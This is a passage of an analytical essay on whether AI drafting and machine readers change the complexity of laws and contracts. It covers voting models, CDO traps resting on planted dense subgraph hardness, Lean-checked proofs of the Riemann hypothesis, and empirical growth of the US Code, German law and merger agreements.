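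The strongest support for the model comes from data on individual members. In parliaments that ended early, less competent members introduced 18 percent more bills and passed 30 percent more laws, and their chances of re-election were 8 to 9 percentage points above average. The researchers judged competence by members' labour-market earnings, a crude measure. Their evidence that officials became slower is weaker still, since it relies partly on how often the word "bureaucracy" appeared on a newspaper's front page.

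### Complexity when the voter can say no

Voters in that model judge a law by what happens after it passes, whereas in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) the voter judges a proposal beforehand. A politician designs a proposal that is good or bad for the voter, and makes it simple or complex. The voter studies it, forms an impression that is more likely to be wrong if the proposal is complex, and accepts or rejects it. The politician gains more from a bad proposal than from a good one, but only if the voter accepts it.

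A complex law is not necessarily a bad one. If the voter is inclined to accept a proposal, reading it can only hurt its chances, so even a politician with a good proposal may complicate it to reduce the risk that the voter misreads it and turns against it. If the voter is inclined to reject, a politician with a bad proposal may simplify it in the hope that the voter misreads it and accepts it.

The model predicts that laws can become more complex whether they are getting better or worse, so their length alone doesn't show which is happening. When the status quo is painful and voters want urgent action, they accept proposals more readily, and laws become worse and more complex. When politicians' interests move closer to those of voters, laws become better but also more complex, because voters trust the politicians and check less. When voters who reject one proposal can easily find another,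 laws become better and simpler.

The result about competition suggests that AI drafting could sometimes help. If an opposition party can write a decent rival bill in an afternoon, legislators have less reason to accept a bad one. But in earlier economic models, firms under competitive pressure make their prices more confusing so that customers can't compare them, and political parties could do the same with their bills.

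Asriyan and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if voters can understand a simple proposal perfectly. Politicians then offer only good proposals and keep them simple. A machine reader could produce this result even without mastering complex texts, because voters would know that anybody with a good proposal would have kept it simple. The reader would have to make almost no errors on simple texts, and the subject would have to allow a simple text, which a flat tax does but a treaty on fishing quotas may not.

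### What has held complexity down

None of these models accounts for the effort of writing, so AI drafting is relevant to them only where this effort was keeping texts short. According to *AI-Generated Law*, an essay Bruce Schneier posted in May 2025, the effort of writing rarely kept laws short. The United Arab Emirates had just announced that AI would help it issue laws up to 70 percent faster. Schneier responded that people would still have to propose, debate and vote on them, and that amending a bill and bargaining over it take much longer than writing it. The modest rise in requests to the House drafting office is consistent with his argument.

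The essay still predicts that AI will make laws more complex, by letting drafters write separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. Some of these provisions would be what the political scientist Amy McKay calls microlegislation, loopholes that a reader may not notice until somebody uses them. A commenter named Felix found this inconsistent. He argued that if the AI applies the legislator's general principle correctly to every case, the law might as well state the principle, and if it misapplies the principle, the result is just bad drafting.

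One answer to Felix is in the January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, which predicts that Congress will use AI-written detail to limit the president's agencies. Spelling out a thousand cases limits the agencies even if every case follows from the principle, because they no longer decide what the principle means. Many special cases also don't follow from any principle, because legislators added them to win somebody's vote.

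The two essays are compatible if bargaining limits how many laws a legislature passes and drafting labour limits how much detail each law contains. Some evidence suggests that drafting labour is scarce. The January essay cites a study of American state legislatures, which found that those with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists. A part-time legislator with no staff could now ask an AI model for a draft instead of copying one, and the resulting bill might be more detailed and use less of the lobbyists' text.

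But bargaining also limits detail, since each special case is one more thing to argue about. It can't limit clauses that opponents fail to notice, so AI drafting would multiply those most easily. The January essay also accepts that members of Congress often prefer vague laws, because agencies then have to make the hard decisions. AI doesn't change that incentive.

Compliance costs have also restrained complexity, because companies that must pay to follow a rule have a reason to fight it. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will soon do nearly all the paperwork that regulation requires, at almost no cost. His example is the EU's AI Act, which is as long as a novel. He thinks a team of lawyers would need weeks to organize its requirements, while a language model can summarize it in seconds. He doesn't count the cost of changing how a business behaves, and he doesn't measure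 what companies save.

Ohm welcomes this as the end of a standard objection to regulation, but he also warns that it could lead to laws "beyond human comprehension". Regulators could write increasingly intricate rules, companies could respond with equally intricate automated compliance, and fraud could go unnoticed between the two. He urges regulators to keep their rules on a human scale even when companies no longer complain. On his account, though, they would have little reason to, because the companies with the most money to lobby for shorter rules would no longer be asking for them. Some duties would still take human time, such as having a company's board review a decision or an agency consult the public.

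Ohm gives an example of a legal duty that already depends on software to do the reading. European copyright law lets website owners forbid certain kinds of automated copying if they say so in a "machine readable" form, which many experts took to mean a short file of instructions for software. According to Ohm, a trial court in Hamburg reasoned that ordinary terms of service, written for people, could also qualify because language models can now read them. The defendant had compiled a list of links to billions of images, and no human staff could have read the terms of service for all of them.

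## When checking is harder than writing

Even a powerful machine reader may not be able to audit everything another machine can write, because some problems are far easier to set than to solve. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but working back to the two factors takes much longer, and for a number with a thousand digits it can take longer than anyone could wait. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes an imaginary contract that contains a thousand-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller has a fair idea what the contract is worth, having made the number by multiplying the factors, but an investment bank would have none, even though the contract fits in a paragraph.

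Nobody sells such a contract, but Arora and colleagues argue that a seller could play a similar trick with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of loans.

### A pool of 100 mortgages

Their shorter article in *Communications of the ACM* starts with a bank that owns 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. One borrower in ten defaults on average, so the pool is worth $90 million. The bank divides the income into two parts, called tranches. The buyer of the senior tranche receives the first $80 million, and the bank keeps the junior tranche, which receives the rest. If borrowers default independently, the buyer loses money only when more than 20 of them default, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand.

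The bank probably knows more about the borrowers than the buyer does. Suppose the true default rate is 15 percent. The whole pool is then worth $5 million less, but the senior tranche's expected value falls by only about $150,000, because the junior tranche absorbs nearly all the loss. The buyer's chance of losing anything rises to about 7 percent. (The article gives roughly 0.1 percent, which is consistent with the lower default rate.) The economist Peter DeMarzo had shown that dividing a single pool this way protects buyers well, partly because a bank that keeps the risky tranche signals confidence in its loans.

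### Hiding bad loans among many pools

A large bank has too many loans for one pool, so it must decide which loans go where. Suppose it sells 100 pools like the one above, with 10,000 mortgages in total. The mortgages fall into 1,000 classes of ten, grouped by region and credit score, and the bank knows that every mortgage in 20 of the classes will default. If it spreads these 200 mortgages evenly, two to a pool, the buyers of the senior tranches can expect to lose about $600,000 in total. If it instead puts 20 of them into each of ten pools, those pools will have about 28 defaults each, and the buyers can expect to lose about $80 million. Because the bank owns the junior tranches, it gains what the buyers lose.

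Buyers can see which classes went into which pool, but they don't know which classes are bad. They could still catch this bank by comparing every pair of pools, because any two of the rigged pools share about 26 classes, while two honestly mixed pools share about ten.

A seller with more and larger pools can hide bad loans better. The random variation in the number of defaults grows only with the square root of a pool's size, so a smaller share of bad loans is enough to make a larger pool fail. In Arora and colleagues' model, a good loan defaults half the time, and the simplest contract pays nothing if defaults exceed their average by about three standard deviations. For that to happen half the time, a pool of 100 needs about 30 bad loans, while a pool of 10,000 needs about 300, or 3 percent. The seller can also draw the bad loans from many different classes, so that no two rigged pools look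 suspiciously alike.

The buyer then has to find a group of classes and a group of pools with too many links between them, without knowing either group in advance. Computer scientists represent this as a graph, with a dot for each class and each pool, and a line wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. Honest mixing places the lines at random, while rigging adds a cluster of extra lines called a planted dense subgraph. A buyer with unlimited computing power could test every possible set of classes. But even in the small example, there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 classes from 1,000, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10^22 years.

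There are cleverer methods than testing every set, such as comparing pairs of pools. But Arora and colleagues assume that if the seller chooses the numbers carefully, no efficient method can tell a rigged portfolio from an honest one. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the portfolio's size. An AI model is also a computer program, so if they are right, a more intelligent model would not solve the problem.

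### What the trap costs

The damage depends on the type of contract. With ordinary tranches, buyers can never lose more than the bad loans would have cost them. If each class contains 100 loans, the paper's formulas imply, ignoring constant factors, that buyers bear about 1 percent of that cost when the seller mixes honestly and about 10 percent when the seller hides a trap. Even with the trap, buyers lose much less than if they had bought the loans directly.

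All-or-nothing contracts are more dangerous because a few bad loans can cancel the payment on all the good loans in the same pool. Buyers can then lose more than the total value of the bad loans. In a CDO built from other all-or-nothing CDOs, a seller who mixes the loans dishonestly can eliminate nearly the whole payment, even though honest mixing would leave almost no risk.

Honest sellers lose too, because buyers have to assume the worst of everyone. A buyer who finds a trap can prove it exists by pointing to the classes and pools involved, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove there isn't one. Arora and colleagues work through an example, with illustrative inputs, of a seller who needs cash and has an average number of bad loans. Selling the loans directly costs this seller about 6 percent of what the portfolio would be worth without bad loans, and selling one large pool in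 tranches costs about 1 percent. Selling many all-or-nothing pools to buyers who suspect a trap costs about 8.5 percent, barely less than the 9 percent cost of selling nothing.

### How far to trust the conjecture

The result depends on an unproven conjecture. CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a Princeton blog post, called the buyer's problem NP-complete, but NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases. Boaz Barak, one of the four researchers, explained in the comments that the result also requires typical cases to be hard, which is a stronger assumption. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary published alongside the magazine article, calls the conjecture plausible but possibly false.

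Its best-studied relative is the planted clique problem. In a population of a million, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people know each other. By chance, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have no more than about 40 members. Someone then introduces 100 of the people to one another. Anyone who could try every combination would easily find this group. But *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that, despite decades of attempts, there is no known efficient algorithm for finding hidden groups much smaller than the square root of the population. The paper's own faster algorithms work only for groups whose size grows in proportion to that square root.

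Researchers have also shown that whole families of algorithms fail. One family uses low-degree polynomials, which roughly means counting small patterns in the graph. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) reports that for planted dense subgraphs, these methods stop working at the same point as the best known algorithms. This evidence became less persuasive in July 2026, when *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the general conjecture that every efficient algorithm fails wherever these methods do. The paper constructs cases where counting patterns doesn't help, but a different test quickly finds the answer, though it doesn't solve the planted clique problem.

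In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) trust the difficulty of planted clique enough to base an encryption scheme partly on it. They add that nobody has yet shown that if the standard planted clique problem is as hard as it looks, its two-sided version, the kind that links classes to pools, is hard too. So Arora and colleagues' assumption could fail even if planted clique is hard. Decades without a solution are also weaker evidence of hardness now that AI is solving old mathematical problems.

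The theorems also describe what happens as the numbers grow without limit. Arora and colleagues expect the effects to appear once the numbers reach the thousands, but a commenter on the CITP post objected that they had never calculated how long it would take to check real CDOs. Barak agreed that they had not studied products on the market, and added that buyers in practice relied on simulations, which would miss a planted trap. Those buyers were not reading the pools, whether or not they could have. Arora and colleagues accept that faulty pricing models probably explain the losses on real CDOs in the 2008 crisis.

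### Taking away the seller's choice

The trick works only if the seller knows which loans are bad and can choose which pools to put them in, so it can't be done with a single pool. For a bank with many pools, Arora and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a public authority could supply random numbers for mixing the loans. A reader of the CITP post proposed a random number generator that both sides could inspect. But sellers often build pools under other constraints, such as a need to diversify, so they can't always assign loans at random.

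Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes a neater solution. Nobody knows how to check efficiently that an arbitrary arrangement contains no dense cluster, but mathematicians can construct particular arrangements, called expander graphs, and prove that they contain none. A regulator could require sellers to use one of these, or sellers could adopt one to attract buyers. The seller would still choose which loan fills each position, but would gain little by it, because no set of positions is concentrated in a few pools. The buyer would only need to check that the seller used the approved arrangement, which is easy.

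Zuckerman compares this with two simpler rules. The first mixes loans according to a scrambled version of the current time, but a seller can try many different times and use the most profitable one. The second uses the digits of pi, which leaves less room for cheating, but nobody has proved that the digits mix loans fairly. Zuckerman's method also works when loans tend to default together because of a shared cause such as a housing slump. It requires each loan or class of loans to appear in relatively few contracts.

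Changing the payment formula can also help. In an earlier version of their paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009) describe a contract that groups loans in threes, takes the majority result in each group, then groups those results in threes, and so on. To rig it, a seller would need to concentrate the bad loans so heavily that buyers could find the cluster once they knew which loans had defaulted. The contract could then make the seller pay a penalty.

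With ordinary contracts, buyers who wait for the defaults can detect only a crude trap. If every loan in a bad class defaults, buyers can list the bad classes and see where the seller put them. But if default rates range from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in bad ones, half the good classes look just like bad ones, and the trap can stay hidden. Arora and colleagues support this with a theorem about a slightly different model, in which buyers can tell that the portfolio is irregular but can't find the rigged part. Those buyers would struggle to prove their case in court.

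Together, these remedies suggest that even if the conjecture is true, it limits machine readers mainly where institutions let an informed drafter choose the structure freely. Most laws and contracts are not elaborate attempts to hide a pattern. Where someone has a motive to hide one, restricting what the drafter may write could protect readers better than a more powerful machine reader would.

### Proofs that a computer can check

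Mathematical proofs, by contrast, can take more than a century to find, but a computer can check one quickly if its author writes out every step. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model.

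Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At five seconds a line, one person would need about twelve working years to read the code once.

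Mathematicians accepted the proof in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They first confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, was right. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code without errors. To make sure that the code proved the hypothesis and not something that merely resembled it, the communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Finally, they ran the proof through several checking programs, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages, so a mistake in one checker would probably be noticed.

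The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November and also passed. The first version was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be, so length can be a poor measure of the complexity of machine-written text.

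The proof remained hard to understand. Rubinstein began writing a guide to it in the style of ordinary mathematics, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Mathematicians could be sure the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. That is enough for many purposes, but not for a citizen who wants to know the reasons for a rule.

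Machine checking also works on old human texts. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof takes up about 15,000 pages. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of one early part, the odd order theorem, whose original proof was about 250 pages long. If AI can do such work faster, it could help people check much more of what others have written.

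### Whether laws and software have something to prove

People can trust a proof without reading it only if they can read and agree on what it proves. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means reading a few lines and the definitions behind them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how people wrote the formal statement well before anyone had a proof. Alpöge and Claude therefore had no chance to adjust the statement to suit their argument. But if Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, all 17 million lines could have passed every check and still proved something else.

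Some software has a short goal of this kind. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a language called Cedar for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. According to Lean's website, AWS wrote a working model of Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and tested whether the software customers use gives the same answers. The proofs cover the model, and only testing checks whether the software in use matches it. The proofs also can't show whether a hospital gave the right people access to patient records, because that depends on what the hospital wanted.

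AI can write code that passes such checks. In Tau Ceti, a project to extend Lean's mathematical library, people decide what to work on, AI systems write and review the code, and Lean checks the proofs. A software buyer could likewise ask the supplier for a proof along with the code, and AI makes such proofs cheaper to produce. But a complete description of what a payroll system or a shopping website should do may be nearly as long as the program, and someone would have to audit the description. Developers also discover many requirements only when users complain.

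This method suits some parts of statutes, such as the tax credit that a housing subsidy counts as income. Lawmakers could require that no family ever end up with less money because it earned more. That requirement fits in one sentence, but checking it may involve hundreds of pages of rules. If a machine reader found a violation, it could describe the family and show the calculation, and a caseworker could confirm it by hand in minutes. If it reported no violations, people would need a proof or would have to trust the report.

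Even a proof would apply only to a formal translation of the statute. Someone must first decide what counts as income or who belongs to a household, and a court may later decide differently. Contracts have the same problem. A computer can check a loan's interest formula, but it can't prove that a supplier made "reasonable efforts" until people settle what the phrase requires. Drafters often choose such phrases because they can't foresee every case, and making them exact would remove the flexibility both sides wanted.

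A list of requirements also protects people only against the harms they thought to include. A drafter could satisfy the rule about family income and still cut support for people who live alone. Adding more requirements would close such gaps, but the list would eventually become another long text to audit. To keep the mathematicians' advantage, people other than the drafter would have to choose the requirements before seeing the draft.

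Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant while they were still unsure whether it was true. Legislators often disagree about what a housing law is for, and may pass it only because each party expects something different from it. A computer can check whether the law meets a stated goal, but the legislators would first have to agree on one.

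## How much law and contracts have grown

Law and contracts grew for decades before AI could draft them, and drafting became cheaper over the same period. Word processors ended the retyping of old documents, and online databases later gave lawyers thousands of precedents to copy. The period is therefore a rough test of the second of the five steps, that cheaper drafting makes texts longer and more interdependent. Researchers have counted the words and cross-references in American and German law and in large merger agreements, and nearly everything they counted went up, though the reasons are harder to establish.

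### What researchers count

Most studies start by counting words, which is easy to do every year and gives a fair guide to reading time. Researchers also count a text's parts and measure how deeply they are nested. The United States Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject, is a tree of titles, chapters, sections and smaller units. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025) report in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* that its branches can be eleven levels deep. Someone reading a deeply nested provision may have to check the levels above it for conditions and definitions that apply to it.

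Researchers study how provisions depend on one another by treating each section as a point in a network and drawing a line wherever one section cites another. They can also count binding words such as "shall" and "must" to estimate how many duties a text creates, but this count can be too low, because a sentence with a single "must" can require a company to obey forty other rules.

An invented dog law shows how these measures can disagree. Both versions have 44 words.

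| Section | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every dog owner must buy a licence from the local council. | Every dog owner must buy a licence at section 2's price. |
| 2 | A licence costs £10 and lasts for one year from purchase. | A licence costs £10 a year, except where section 4 applies. |
| 3 | Anyone keeping an unlicensed dog must pay a fine of £20. | Anyone breaking section 1 must pay double the section 2 price. |
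| 4 | Owners over seventy pay £5 for a licence instead of £10. | Owners over seventy pay half the price that section 2 sets. |

Both versions use "must" twice, but the second has five cross-references and the first has none. Suppose a 75-year-old has an unlicensed dog. Under section 3 of the first version, the fine is £20. In the second version, section 3 refers to section 2, which leads to section 4 and back again, and the fine could be either £20 or £10.

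Cross-references can also make a law easier to maintain. If the price rises to £12, the drafter of the second version changes one number, while the drafter of the first must remember to correct section 4 as well. A count of references also misses some dependencies. Section 4 of the first version doesn't cite section 2, but it changes what section 2 means for older owners.

Another measure, Shannon entropy, describes how varied a text's vocabulary is. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each word's share of the text. A text that repeats one word a hundred times scores 0, and a text of a hundred different words scores 6.6. Bommarito and Katz (2010), in *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code*, reason that a section covering many concepts is harder to understand than one on a single subject, and that varied words are a sign of varied concepts. But the tangled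 version of the dog law scores slightly lower than the plain one, 4.75 against 4.85, because it repeats the word "section" so often.

All these measures describe the text, but legibility depends on what readers can find out from it. Vivo and colleagues describe a measure that comes closer, the average time a simulated reader would take to reach a particular provision by moving at random through a statute's structure. In their example, the reader searches Britain's Housing Act 1985 for the number of tenants a landlord may put in a house with a given number of rooms. Real readers have indexes and search engines, so the simulated times are mainly useful for comparing statutes. Katz and Bommarito's *Measuring the Complexity of the Law* (2014) combines structure, language and interdependence to rank the titles of the US Code. Like any combined ranking, it depends on how much weight each factor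 gets.

### The United States Code since 1934

Bommarito and Katz compared copies of the U.S. Code from October 2008 and March 2010. In those 17 months it grew from 22.8 million words to 24.2 million, a net gain of about 2,700 words a day. At 240 words a minute, a person could read the new text in about eleven minutes a day, but would need about 1,700 hours to read the whole Code. Citations between sections rose 4.5 percent, from 82,208 to 85,921, while the word count rose 6.1 percent, so the Code became longer without becoming more densely connected. Some of the growth may have been a backlog, because the office that compiles the Code can't keep pace with Congress.

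Seventeen months is too short to show a trend. Jeong and colleagues assembled editions from 1926 to 2023 but excluded the first from their analysis because its surviving text has too many errors. The older editions exist only as scanned pages, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct misreadings such as "Sienators". To test this method, they corrected scans of the 1994 and 2000 editions in the same way and found that the results closely matched the official digital text.

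Their chart shows the Code growing steadily from 1934 onwards, so decades of growth came before word processors. The title on public health and welfare, a minor one in the 1930s, became the largest and one of the best connected to other titles. Most of the added text reused words already there. Doubling the text of an average title increases its number of different words by only about 39 percent.

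Bommarito and Katz found that entropy, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is, was rising within sections, while Jeong and colleagues found a long decline across the Code as a whole. These findings could both be true. Jeong and colleagues divide entropy by the highest score possible for a vocabulary of that size, which removes the effect of having more words. A longer section also has room for more subjects, even if the Code as a whole increasingly repeats the same phrases. Jeong and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that legal language is becoming standardized. Standard phrases can help a reader who has learned them, but they can also be padding, and entropy doesn't distinguish the two.

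Totals from different studies are not comparable. Jeong and colleagues include headings, historical notes and records of revisions, which make up about 54 percent of the words in a typical title of the Code. Other researchers count only the statutory text, but they differ in how they divide it into words. One later study counted 21.4 million words in the 2019 Code, fewer than Bommarito and Katz had found eleven years earlier, so combining the two series would make the Code appear to have shrunk.

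### Statutes and regulations in two countries

That lower count comes from *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021), which applied one method to federal statutes and regulations in the United States and Germany for every year from 1998 to 2019. Regulations are the detailed rules that government agencies issue under powers the legislature has given them. The last two columns of the table show the number of cross-references divided by the number of words.

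| Body of law | Words in 1998 | Words in 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in cross-references | References per 1,000 words, 1998 | References per 1,000 words, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | 41% | 40% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | 92% | 159% | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | 54% | 67% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
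| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | 39% | 41% | 8.6 | 8.7 |

American statutes and German regulations kept about the same density of references, so the work of checking them should have grown roughly in line with their length. American regulations are worrying because reading them once would have taken about 3,000 hours in 1998 and 5,900 in 2019, more than three working years, and each page now has about a third more references. Agencies write these rules, so the fastest growth has been in text that members of Congress don't draft and rarely vote on.

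The counts cover only references from statutes to statutes and from regulations to regulations. They exclude references from regulations to statutes, which grew by about 80 percent in both countries. Coupette and colleagues also counted only references to particular sections in standard formats, so they missed references to a whole chapter or to an act by its popular name. The counts leave out definitions that apply without being cited, such as a definition of "state" that can exclude Washington DC from a programme.

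However, much of the growth in references is easier to cope with than it looks. Most sections are cited rarely or never, and a small number are cited very often. In 2019 about 45 percent of American sections neither cited another section nor were cited by one. By contrast, about 2,700 American sections cite the one on public access to government information, which a lawyer has to learn only once. Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of finding one's way around the law has grown more slowly than the number of references.

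The share of isolated sections is falling, though. The largest group of sections linked by citations, directly or through other sections, grew from about 40 to nearly 50 percent of all sections in the United States, and from about 55 to 65 percent in Germany. In Germany, the most heavily cited sections also increasingly cite others, so a reader who follows one reference is more likely to need to follow a second.

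Law can also shrink, as it did in Germany. The number of federal acts rose from about 1,550 in 1994 to more than 1,800 in 2005, then fell back to about 1,550 by 2011 after a deliberate clean-up. For a few years, German ministries assigned people to decide which old provisions were no longer needed. Parliament passed eight statutes in 2006 just to remove old law, and the number of words, structural parts and references in German statutes and regulations all fell that year. The number of words soon began to rise again.

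In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020) studied which subjects accounted for the growth of American and German statutes. From 1994 to 2018, both countries' statutes grew to more than one and a half times their 1994 size. The official headings were too broad to identify the subjects, since the American title on public health and welfare also covers energy policy and space, so the researchers grouped chapters that cite each other heavily. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both countries, and taxes, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly.

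Katz and colleagues suggest that a more diverse and interconnected society may need more diverse and interconnected rules. This is plausible, since a government that pays for more people's medical care has to specify who qualifies and what it will pay for, whatever it costs to write the rules. But the pattern would look the same if legislators had added needless detail to the subjects they cared about most. Katz and colleagues leave the cause to later research, which would have to compare changes in law with changes in how people live and do business.

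They also point out that net growth understates how much legislators change. If an amendment replaces 1,000 words with 1,000 others, the Code stays the same length, but someone still has to check the new words and work out the effect of removing the old ones. Audit capacity has to match the whole flow of changes, which none of these series measures.

### Why merger agreements doubled in length

American merger agreements have grown faster than any of these bodies of law. In *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, Coates (2016) collected 564 contracts in which one American company agreed to buy another that was publicly traded. To keep the deals similar, he included only cash purchases of more than $100 million and left out industries such as banking and insurance. The average agreement grew from 16,994 words in 1994 to 44,730 in 2014, an increase of 163 percent. Reading it at normal speed would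 have taken about 70 minutes in 1994 and more than three hours in 2014.

Coates considered three explanations for the growth. The first is that lawyers are grandstanding. They add words that change nothing, because clients can't easily judge a contract's quality but can see that their lawyers have been busy. If so, agreements should grow steadily in every part without covering new subjects. The second is that lawyers are reacting to new statutes, court rulings and failed deals, in which case new subjects should appear soon after those events. The third is that lawyers are innovating by inventing terms that help deals close faster or more reliably.

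Coates compared 50 agreements from 1994–97 with 50 from 2011–14, section by section, and then looked for the most important new sections in the full sample. Many were clearly reactions to new laws, prosecutions or lawsuits. None of the early agreements had the target company vouch for its disclosure controls, but 83 percent of the late ones did, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. Promises about bribery rose from 3 percent of agreements to 38 percent as American prosecutors brought more bribery cases. Clauses naming the court that would hear a dispute rose from 21 percent to nearly all, after a series of expensive lawsuits over collapsed deals.

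His best example of innovation is the top-up option. A buyer can offer to purchase shares directly from a company's shareholders, and if it gets 90 percent of the shares, it can acquire the rest without a shareholder vote. A top-up option lets a buyer that falls short make up the difference with new shares from the company. It first appeared in 1999, and by 2009–14 it was in 80 percent of the deals that used such an offer. Deals with the option took 56 days to close and none failed, while those without it took 71 days. Lawyers may have used the option mainly in deals that were already likely to go smoothly, so it may not fully explain these differences.

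Sections that were new or much more common in the later group added 8,591 words to the average agreement. Coates concludes that substantive new terms made up at least about 20 percent of the growth, but his own figures imply a higher share. The 8,591 words were 20.7 percent of the average later agreement's total length, but roughly a third of the growth. Coates accepts that most of the growth remains unexplained.

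A clause on a new subject may add little legal effect. Older agreements already contained a general promise that the company obeyed the law, which Coates acknowledges gave buyers almost the same right to walk away as the later promise about disclosure controls. He thinks the specific wording is still useful because it prompts the company's officers to check their controls before signing. He also found some padding, such as an agreement that "irrevocably grants" an option and then calls the option irrevocable.

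The steadiness of the growth somewhat supports the grandstanding explanation. Agreements gained about 1,200 words a year, and the calendar year alone accounts for 93 percent of the variation in average length. But dozens of separate reactions, each in a different part of the contract, could also produce steady growth overall.

### The dispute over churning

The law professors Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns reached a harsher conclusion in 2016. By Coates's account, they compared each of 12,000 merger agreements with the earlier agreement it most resembled. On average, lawyers had rewritten more than half the text, although the substance was similar. Anderson and Manns called this "editorial churning". They argued that it increases fees and risk, and that lawyers could avoid it by using standard forms instead of whichever old contract is most readily available.

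Coates objects that lawyers usually combine several old contracts, including at least one from each side, so comparing a new contract with just one overstates how much they rewrite. The method also seems to give changes in punctuation the same weight as whole new clauses. Anderson and Manns also compressed most of the documents to save computing time, which makes similar texts look different. Fewer than 4 percent of the agreements they compared in full were less than 10 percent similar to their model, compared with 83 percent of the compressed ones.

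His strongest point is that they ignored growth. If an agreement keeps every old clause and adds 5,000 words on a new subject, their method counts the addition as rewriting. These objections are a good reason to distrust the estimate that lawyers rewrite half of each agreement. They don't show that churning is rare, because Coates mostly counted new sections and examined the rewording of only a few. Churning could account for much of the growth he couldn't explain. Coates had also negotiated more than 50 large deals as a partner in a law firm, so he knows the work unusually well but also has a reason to think well of it.

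Churning contract wording would take up reviewers' time even if it never changed a contract's effect, because a reviewer who finds a familiar clause in new words has to read it closely to learn that it still does the same thing. A longer contract that repeats last year's clauses exactly could be quicker to check than a reworded one.

### Copying is easier than deleting

In *Merger Agreements Are Too Long* (November 2025), Sawyer blames easy copying for the agreements' length. She is global co-head of mergers at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, but wrote in a personal capacity. She recalls that merger agreements between public companies were about 50 pages long when she started in 2000, and the average has since more than doubled. Lawyers now begin by collecting the public agreements of the other side, its competitors and its law firm, then use software, lately with AI, to help assemble a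 draft from the pieces.

Lawyers using this method add clauses and almost never remove any, which Sawyer calls "feature creep". Her best evidence is the clause that lets a buyer withdraw if the target's business suffers serious harm. Lawyers list events that don't count, such as a general recession. A 2009 survey by the American Bar Association analysed five such exceptions that had become customary, and by the 2024 survey the list had more than tripled. Sawyer says there is little sign that anyone relies on the extra ones. She also describes a bias towards recent events. For example, almost every agreement since COVID-19 has mentioned pandemics, whether or not they are a serious risk to the business.

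She makes a similar complaint about the documents that companies send shareholders before a merger vote, which have also become much longer. The median settlement of merger lawsuits in Delaware's main business court rose from $12.2 million in 2014 to $16.5 million in 2024, which is little change after inflation. The extra disclosure has not visibly lowered settlements, although they might have been higher without it.

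This is one experienced lawyer's opinion, and most of the growth she describes came before lawyers had AI that could draft, but her explanation of it is convincing. Adding a clause takes seconds, while removing one requires somebody to establish that the deal doesn't need it and to take the blame if they are wrong. Jenkins (2025), in *M&A Agreements*, reports that one reader asked in response whether clients would pay for the trimming. AI could make trimming cheaper too, but lawyers would still worry about being blamed. They do delete terms under market pressure. Coates found that two-thirds of early agreements let the buyer withdraw if it couldn't raise the money, and none of the late ones did.

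Lawyers who copy a clause for long enough can also become unsure what it means. Coates describes research by Choi, Gulati and Scott on a clause in government bonds that promises investors equal treatment with other creditors. Lawyers had copied the clause for two centuries, and several versions were in use. After two prominent court rulings, lawyers drafting new bonds converged on one of the existing versions and made no effort to preserve the differences. Choi, Gulati and Scott took this as evidence that the differences had stopped meaning anything to the people who wrote them.

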